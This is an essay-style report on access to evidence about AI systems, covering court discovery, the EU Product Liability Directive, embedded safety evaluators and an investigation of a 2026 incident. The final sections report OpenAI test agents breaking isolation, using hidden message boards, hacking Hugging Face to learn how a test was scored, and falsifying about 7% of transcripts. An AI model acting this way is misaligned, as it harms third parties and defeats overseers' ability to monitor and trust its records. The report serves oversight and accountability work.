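According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein found no authority requiring Wang to order the least burdensome form of disclosure or to explain specifically why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative. Starting with the least intrusive evidence is good practice, but an American court does not have to require it.

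Some of this reasoning is weak. Users disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, not to a newspaper's lawyers. Leaving billions of other conversations out of the sample doesn't protect the people whose conversations are in it. The protective order gives them more protection, because it stops the newspapers from publishing what they find or using it for other purposes.

Data Privacy and Security Insider points out a better reason to hand over the full sample. If one side controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match, the other can't check that the results are complete or test a different explanation. A search for matching strings of words finds copied paragraphs but may miss a close paraphrase, which could also replace a visit to the newspaper's website. If OpenAI's classifier decided which conversations were about news, OpenAI would in effect be choosing the evidence used to test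 its own defence.

Both sides could have got most of what they needed if the newspapers' expert had run her own searches on all 20 million conversations in a locked system and taken away only the totals, the matches and a small random sample. A company that wants a narrow order should offer something like this early. OpenAI made its detailed proposal on 30 October, more than two weeks after the newspapers had demanded everything, and under that proposal OpenAI would have run the searches.

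Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March 2026. These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. Later logs would be poor evidence of how often ChatGPT repeated such works before the filter.

In July the newspapers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They alleged that an employee's testimony contradicted what the company had told them about its ability to search its logs and training data. If they are right, the original reason for using a sample was at least partly false. Before negotiating over alternatives, an outsider who is told that a search is impossible should ask the company to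 let an engineer explain why under oath. In November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright dispute without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### When a court needs source code

The newspapers could test their claims about ChatGPT's answers by reading its answers. A criminal defendant may have no comparable way to test a program whose result is the evidence against him.

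*State v. Pickett*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in February 2021, concerned a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Police had found items carrying a mixture of several people's DNA, which is hard to interpret by conventional methods. Prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program from the company Cybergenetics, to link the mixture to Corey Pickett. The program calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | Pickett contributed) / P(DNA data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

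A ratio of a million means that the data would be a million times more probable if Pickett's DNA was in the mixture than if it was not. Scientists can test such a program on mixtures they have made from known people's DNA, and Cybergenetics pointed to many such studies. These tests show whether the program usually favours the right person, but they can't directly confirm that the ratio in a particular case should be a million and not a thousand, because that depends on the program's assumptions about how DNA degrades and how people's DNA overlaps. The defence wanted to see how the code implemented those assumptions.

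Cybergenetics would let an expert inspect the code and take handwritten notes, but not make copies, and the expert would have to accept liability of $1 million if the material leaked. The trial judge refused to order less restrictive terms. The company also argued that the code was too long for inspection to be useful, since a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

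The appeals court ordered access, holding that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the source code of novel DNA software under a suitable protective order, so that he can challenge its reliability before a jury hears the result. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else particular to the case. Pickett's lawyers were also entitled to documents on the program's design, testing, reported bugs and changes. An expert can use these to find the few thousand lines that matter, which removes much of the objection about the code's length.

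Experience with other DNA programs supported the ruling. Outside experts who examined the code of a program developed by New York City's medical examiner found a function that dropped some data from the calculation. The published descriptions had not mentioned this function, and validation studies had not revealed it to outsiders.

Courts disagree about when a defendant should have access to source code. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a murder defendant access to TrueAllele's code because he had not shown that he needed it. Both courts considered need, which is also a criterion in Article 74, but the New Jersey court gave more weight to how a jury would interpret a number that the defence could not examine. A defendant challenging a language model's output would probably need tests of the model more than access to its code.

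### When a company produces nothing

In the Tesla case, Judge Bloom would not treat the car as defective without better evidence that the company had hidden the crash data on purpose. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to benefit when a company does not disclose evidence. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

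Under Article 9, a person who claims compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The judge must consider the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and can take measures to keep trade secrets confidential. The judge can also require a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so that a company can't comply by sending masses of raw logs. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant.

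Under Article 10, if a company fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The claimant doesn't need to show bad faith. She still has to prove her injury and that the defect caused it, although the court will also presume causation if the injury is typical of that kind of defect.

Suppose a robot lawnmower that uses an AI camera to avoid obstacles runs over a child's foot. The parents have photographs, a hospital report and a neighbour who saw it happen, which is enough to make the claim plausible. They ask for the camera images and software version from that minute, and the manufacturer refuses, so the court presumes that the mower was defective. The manufacturer can still rebut that presumption. If somebody had taped over the camera, the easiest way to prove it would be to produce the withheld images.

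A manufacturer that keeps no images can say that it has nothing at its disposal. The Directive partly closes this gap. If another law required the product to keep a log and it didn't, the court can presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A manufacturer that kept no records in order to avoid disclosing them could therefore still lose, and it would have no records to defend itself with.

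The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover a refused loan, discrimination on its own, or a coffee machine that the retailer won't take back. In England, the customer would probably use the small claims procedure, in which each side normally sends only the documents it intends to rely on. She should first ask the retailer in writing for the log entry for her conversation, so that a refusal will count against the retailer, and then ask the judge to direct the retailer to produce it.

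EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person there can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but can't apply a presumption that national law rules out. A claimant should therefore check whether her country's new law is in force and when the product went on sale. A substantial software update after the deadline may count as a new product.

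### Whether the public may see the evidence

A protective order can keep evidence between the parties while they prepare a case. Once they file the evidence with the court, the public normally has a right to see it, and a company that wants to keep it secret has to justify the secrecy again.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The defendants asked the court to keep her conversations with ChatGPT sealed.

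*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 to keep the conversations from the public. She held that the defendants had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

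OpenAI had cited a Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law that protects electronic communications to justify sealing. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and that the province opposed it. In the month or more since the requests were filed, nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI had also failed to show that the American law applied to ChatGPT. Companies that cite other people's interests to justify secrecy should expect judges to check whether those people want it.

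The ruling treated harmful content differently depending on what the public could learn from it. Corley agreed to the plaintiffs' request to redact passages with tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons, but refused their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. A central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT had responded to somebody who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including when she allegedly asked for violent sexualised fantasies. Redacting those exchanges would have hidden part of the conduct the plaintiffs were suing over. Corley ordered the release of the other conversations on 8 December and told both sides to meet within 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for sealing the passages on weapons.

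## Giving outside evaluators continuing access inside a company

Courts and regulators usually ask for a company's records after something has gone wrong, but some claims need checking earlier and more often. For example, a vendor may say that its unreleased models pose little risk, or that its staff would notice one misbehaving. The evidence for these claims changes every week, and the vendor will never publish most of it.

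One solution is to let a few outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside a company with some of the access its staff have. The evaluators see the confidential evidence, and the public reads their conclusions and the reasoning behind them. This would be too much trouble for ordinary products, but it may be worthwhile for the handful of companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models.

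Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant to safety, for reasons of security and commercial secrecy.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to benefit from the argument. However, the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, because OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing and no check of a finished model could have caught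 them.

An evaluator with inside access can also notice when a company's public statement is more confident than its private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt it left out. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

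### How much an evaluator has to see

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They can conclude that those systems met the company's claims during the audit, assuming the company gave them honest information. At each higher level, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's honesty. The fourth level requires continuous checking that would expose a company trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

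Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. The limits of black-box and white-box testing described earlier determine what an evaluator can conclude at each level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A dangerous ability exists, if a test reveals it; a clean result is weak evidence |
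| AL2 | Grey-box, which means some access beyond ordinary replies | Substantial | A clean result means more, because the evaluator can look for abilities that ordinary replies conceal |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A clean result is the best available evidence, though still not proof |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels correspond to the different standards in the code, though they accept that those standards may change.

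An arrangement can score well on one of these scales and badly on the other. An evaluator with complete access to a model's weights can search it thoroughly, but if the company chose which model to show, the evaluator may not know whether staff are using a more dangerous one. To find out, the evaluator needs to see the company's records and talk to its employees.

Deeper access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed anything sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses.

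The precautions should match what a thief could get. For ordinary queries, a spending limit and a key that expires would contain most of the damage. Unreleased models need stronger precautions. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, which they discuss by codename. When evaluators need training records or internal documents, the on-site visits described earlier are probably safest.

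### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The agreements that followed differ a good deal.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian news site, Сизов (2026) reported that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

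OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of several of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo and Transluce also published their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

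| Agreement | Subject | Access and duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; continuing | Anthropic can't veto a report but can remove material in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
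| OpenAI with Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Specialists who analyse the models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| OpenAI with METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |
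| OpenAI with Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may ask for removals, and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs and supplying devices and a workspace. METR also took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, though it used free tokens (units of model use).

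OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have improved. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and their terms were confidential. An assessor who had to drop a finding might not have been free to explain why. Apollo can now describe the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce will report which requests for more access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

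OpenAI's principles for assessors also include giving the company time to fix problems before the public hears about them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give companies this time because the details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. That reason would seldom justify delaying the news that a safety claim was false, since an evaluator can usually report this without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

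### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September and signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out five conditions for credible work of this kind. Neither company fully meets them. Staff of Transluce and METR signed in a personal capacity, so evaluators were partly writing the terms they would like to work under, but the conditions are still sensible.

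Anthropic comes much closer on access. The letter asks for the same access that a company's highly privileged employees have, except where it would expose customers' or other people's sensitive data. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI offers its assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data, but chooses which resources to offer according to each assessment's needs.

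The letter calls for several organisations with different expertise and the freedom to say where they disagree, and OpenAI does better than Anthropic on variety. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. METR has at least used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

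The letter also requires evaluators to be meaningfully independent and to have no other significant commercial business with the company. Goodfire is the one evaluator that may not qualify. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should treat its findings more like a supplier's than an auditor's.

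The letter would allow a company to remove material from publication only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. It also calls for evaluators to be able to talk directly to the company's board. Transluce can do that, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes well beyond the letter's exceptions. Those are the models that outsiders can't test themselves and for which embedding evaluators makes the most sense.

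The remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. A company can't withhold payment from an evaluator that takes no fee, but it can decline to renew access after a report it dislikes. OpenAI already decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends. It has good reasons to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but if it rejected somebody for being too critical, Transluce would need to be able to say so.

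### Whom the evaluators may talk to

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack, where staff message each other. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

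This is a serious restriction, because employees know which records an evaluator hasn't thought to request. An employee who is worried about a training run may not want to say so with the company listening. Von Arx said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

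Apollo needs those statements because it can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and employees' mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony that no document supports, which is often the most revealing kind. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can still learn that OpenAI suppressed something.

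Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but said that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because a six-week pilot on one company's tests falls far short of access like an employee's. The pilot is still useful, and OpenAI could reasonably have presented it as a first step, as Transluce did.

### A report without most of its evidence

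METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that even deep access can leave the public with little to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees on the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

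METR published some of the numbers. Its main measure, based on a combined score from many tests, was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Readers can see that the estimate depends heavily on the method.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this report it had the right to remove "any non-public information", which is far broader than the categories it had announced in October. This may be because the assessment began before that announcement, but someone who had read only the announcement would have expected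 a fuller report.

METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Its report also includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have thought the conclusion rested entirely on the published numbers.

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the rest of the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

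Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says the material would help its competitors, which is a reason not to publish it, but competitors wouldn't see a report that a committee read in confidence. Anthropic could fairly ask how the committee would store the report and who would see it. The MPs would also need expert help, because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

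That uncertainty is also the best reason to publish more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. Readers will have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets other companies copy what works and lets scientists who don't profit from faster development contribute. It also makes an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator easier to spot. Cotra worked on METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and thinks that a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as she can. Readers of the Anthropic report can't do the same, however good METR's judgement was.

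### Independence from a company that can end the access

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power and Anthropic's accountability. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't remove the examiner, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, METR can question and judge the company, but any consequences have to come from someone else who reads the report.

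Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

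The criticism of METR's authority is correct, and the one about staff has some merit, since two and a half people can't follow everything at a company of Anthropic's size. The criticism of personal ties is harder to judge. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked with or befriended people at the companies. METR's partial disagreement over the early warning threshold, published after Gyges wrote, shows that the ties don't prevent all criticism, but not whether METR would publish a finding that could stop a profitable release.

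METR is under less financial pressure than an ordinary auditor, whose client pays the bill. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive a dispute with any one company. A reader would still want to know who the donors are and whether they own shares in AI companies.

Evaluators can easily list their ties to a company and keep anyone with a close friend or partner there off the team that assesses it. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". A second evaluator from a different social circle, reading the same evidence, would be a better safeguard than listing ties or excluding people. Only a law or a fixed-term contract can remove the dependence on the company's goodwill, and the contract would have to prevent the company from ending access because of what the evaluator finds.

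Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely affect companies' decisions. A company could address this by stating in advance what it will do if an evaluator rejects one of its safety claims, such as postponing a release until its board has replied in writing.

### What a redaction clause has to say

A reader who can't see the evidence has to judge the rules under which somebody removed it. A company and an evaluator could agree on a clause like this invented one, written from the evaluator's side, and print it at the front of every report:

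> The company may ask us to remove information only if publishing it would expose a private person or a customer's data, weaken security, reveal legal advice, or disclose a trade secret that the company identifies to us. It may not ask us to remove a conclusion, or to remove evidence because it is unfavourable. It must ask within 14 days of receiving our draft. We will mark each removal with its category, and say whether we agree with it and whether any conclusion depends on the removed material. If we disagree, an arbitrator we both named before the work began will decide within another 14 days. The company's board and the relevant regulator will receive the full report. We will publish the removed material after 12 months unless the arbitrator finds that publishing it would still cause harm.

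The contract needs a closed list of reasons for which the company can remove information. A right to remove "any non-public information" would cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since evaluators don't need to be embedded to learn what is already public. Even "trade secret" can be interpreted broadly, so the clause requires the company to identify the secret and lets someone else settle any dispute. Transluce can take its disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, which is better than nothing, but both are on OpenAI's side.

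The evaluator's comments on each removal matter almost as much as the limits. METR (2026) did some of this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. It had the unredacted version and assessed the removals by set criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons. An evaluator can put some pressure on the company by calling a removal unjustified, without revealing the removed material.

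The evaluator could also help readers by stating what it would have concluded from the published evidence alone. If METR had written that the public numbers supported only a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and that the removed evidence had persuaded it to settle on about two, readers would know how much they were taking on trust, and a committee like Byrne's would know which evidence to ask for.

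## Investigating a serious incident

An embedded evaluator agrees on access before starting work. After a serious incident, outsiders may have to negotiate access while the company is still repairing its systems, and the repairs can destroy records. The work should go in this order:

1. Preserve the records, including any that the repairs would erase.
2. Fix the scope, meaning the questions, dates and systems to examine.
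3. Obtain the raw evidence and check that it is complete.
4. Test the possible explanations, by running the system again if necessary.
5. Publish the findings and say what the company withheld.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

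OpenAI was running a test, but the lessons also apply to deployed agents. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, although OpenAI had switched off the model's filters against hacking for the test. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. Anyone investigating a deployed agent would face the same difficulties. The company would hold most of the records, nobody could read them all, and the agent might have altered some of them.

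OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with them under contract, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI agreed at the outset to let them describe the terms and limits of their work, and they do so in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

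| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Questions | Seven: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning; conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
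| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning |

### Preserving the records

OpenAI erased some of the evidence during an early repair. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage in Artifactory, the internal service from which they downloaded software packages. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left for each other in the old copy. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

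Engineers restoring a service don't usually think about evidence, so a company should require them to copy the affected system before they begin any security repair.

The agents soon set up a new message board. It survived, but OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over machines running Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had done so, since the attempts they found had failed. But they had no transcripts from those later days and couldn't rule it out.

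OpenAI could hardly have made the copy when the attack ended on 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. This delay is a good argument for the tamper-evident logs described earlier, which protect records before anyone knows they matter.

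### Who chose the questions

The two sides agreed on the seven questions on 29 July. Six closely resembled questions that METR had just proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the incident. The question was reasonable and the answer was useful, because it showed that perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs in the test were impossible to exploit in the permitted way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But a company that can add questions can also steer an inquiry towards the explanation it prefers, such as a badly designed test rather than a badly trained model.

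OpenAI also chose the dates. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, but the investigators were not allowed to check this claim. It said that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, which the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account supported.

The trouble began before the attack on Hugging Face and continued after it. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the first in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Anyone judging whether OpenAI had been careful enough would want to start there, but the investigators' remit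 did not cover the company's conduct.

The narrow scope made the work quick. The investigators published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. They could have kept most of that speed even if the agreement had let them examine earlier or later dates when the evidence pointed there.

### Checking that the evidence was complete

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

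On the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That is a sensible way to find an attack, but it misses agents that helped in ways the searcher did not think of.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On 3 August, the investigators had asked for broader data, but OpenAI had preferred to go ahead with the existing data because collecting the rest would take much longer. After the 30% estimate, OpenAI collected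 a fuller set and invited the investigators back.

The new set came from a simple search for every agent in the test that had used the main message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and believed they had found the agent behind six more. They concluded that the agents in the set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, though the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% because some had gaps. "Well over" is slightly generous, because with one message in 100 unattributed, the upper bound on the missing share is just under 5%.

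The third visit changed both the findings and the confidence in them. With nearly all the transcripts, the investigators could see who had written and read each message, and so reconstruct the order of events. They found that agents had tampered with transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed, and that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name.

OpenAI deserves credit for the two extra visits, which it had not promised. Without them, the public would have received a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. Investigators should insist on a right to return, and should trace a random sample on the first day instead of the eighth. Tracing a sample works for ordinary systems too. An examiner of the retailer's refund agent could pick 100 refunds from the bank's records and look for the conversation behind each one.

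### Records need a second source

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A transcript therefore can't be the only evidence of what an agent did, even if the company hands it over complete and unedited. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skillful ones would have been harder to find.

A second source of evidence is most useful if the agent can't write to it. In this case, Hugging Face had its own. The Decoder reports that the company's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. For a refund agent, the bank's records would show whether money had left the account, whatever the agent's log contained.

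The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them all in the time available. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock, then checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved and found the estimates quite accurate in most cases.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so a single long transcript could take weeks. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

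The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One reader overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to take the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One, for example, described an agent's deception of Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive.

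GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that depending on the model could weaken the investigation. But they thought the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. They ran twelve searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour, and even with AI they didn't have time to use much of the analysis from three of them.

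It would be useful to have a second model, from another developer, read the transcripts too, because it is less likely to share the first model's biases. OpenAI might object to sending its secrets to a competitor, but it could run an openly published model on its own machines. The investigators could also plant a few transcripts containing known misconduct and count how many each model caught.

### What the investigation could not answer

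The investigators could describe what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but could not explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

This ruled out the most informative experiment, repeating the test with one thing changed. For example, the investigators could not give the same model only possible tasks to see whether it would still cheat. Their answer about the effect of the test is plausible, but they inferred it from transcripts. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents may have accepted instructions from each other because they were trained to work together in certain cases, but checking this was out of scope.

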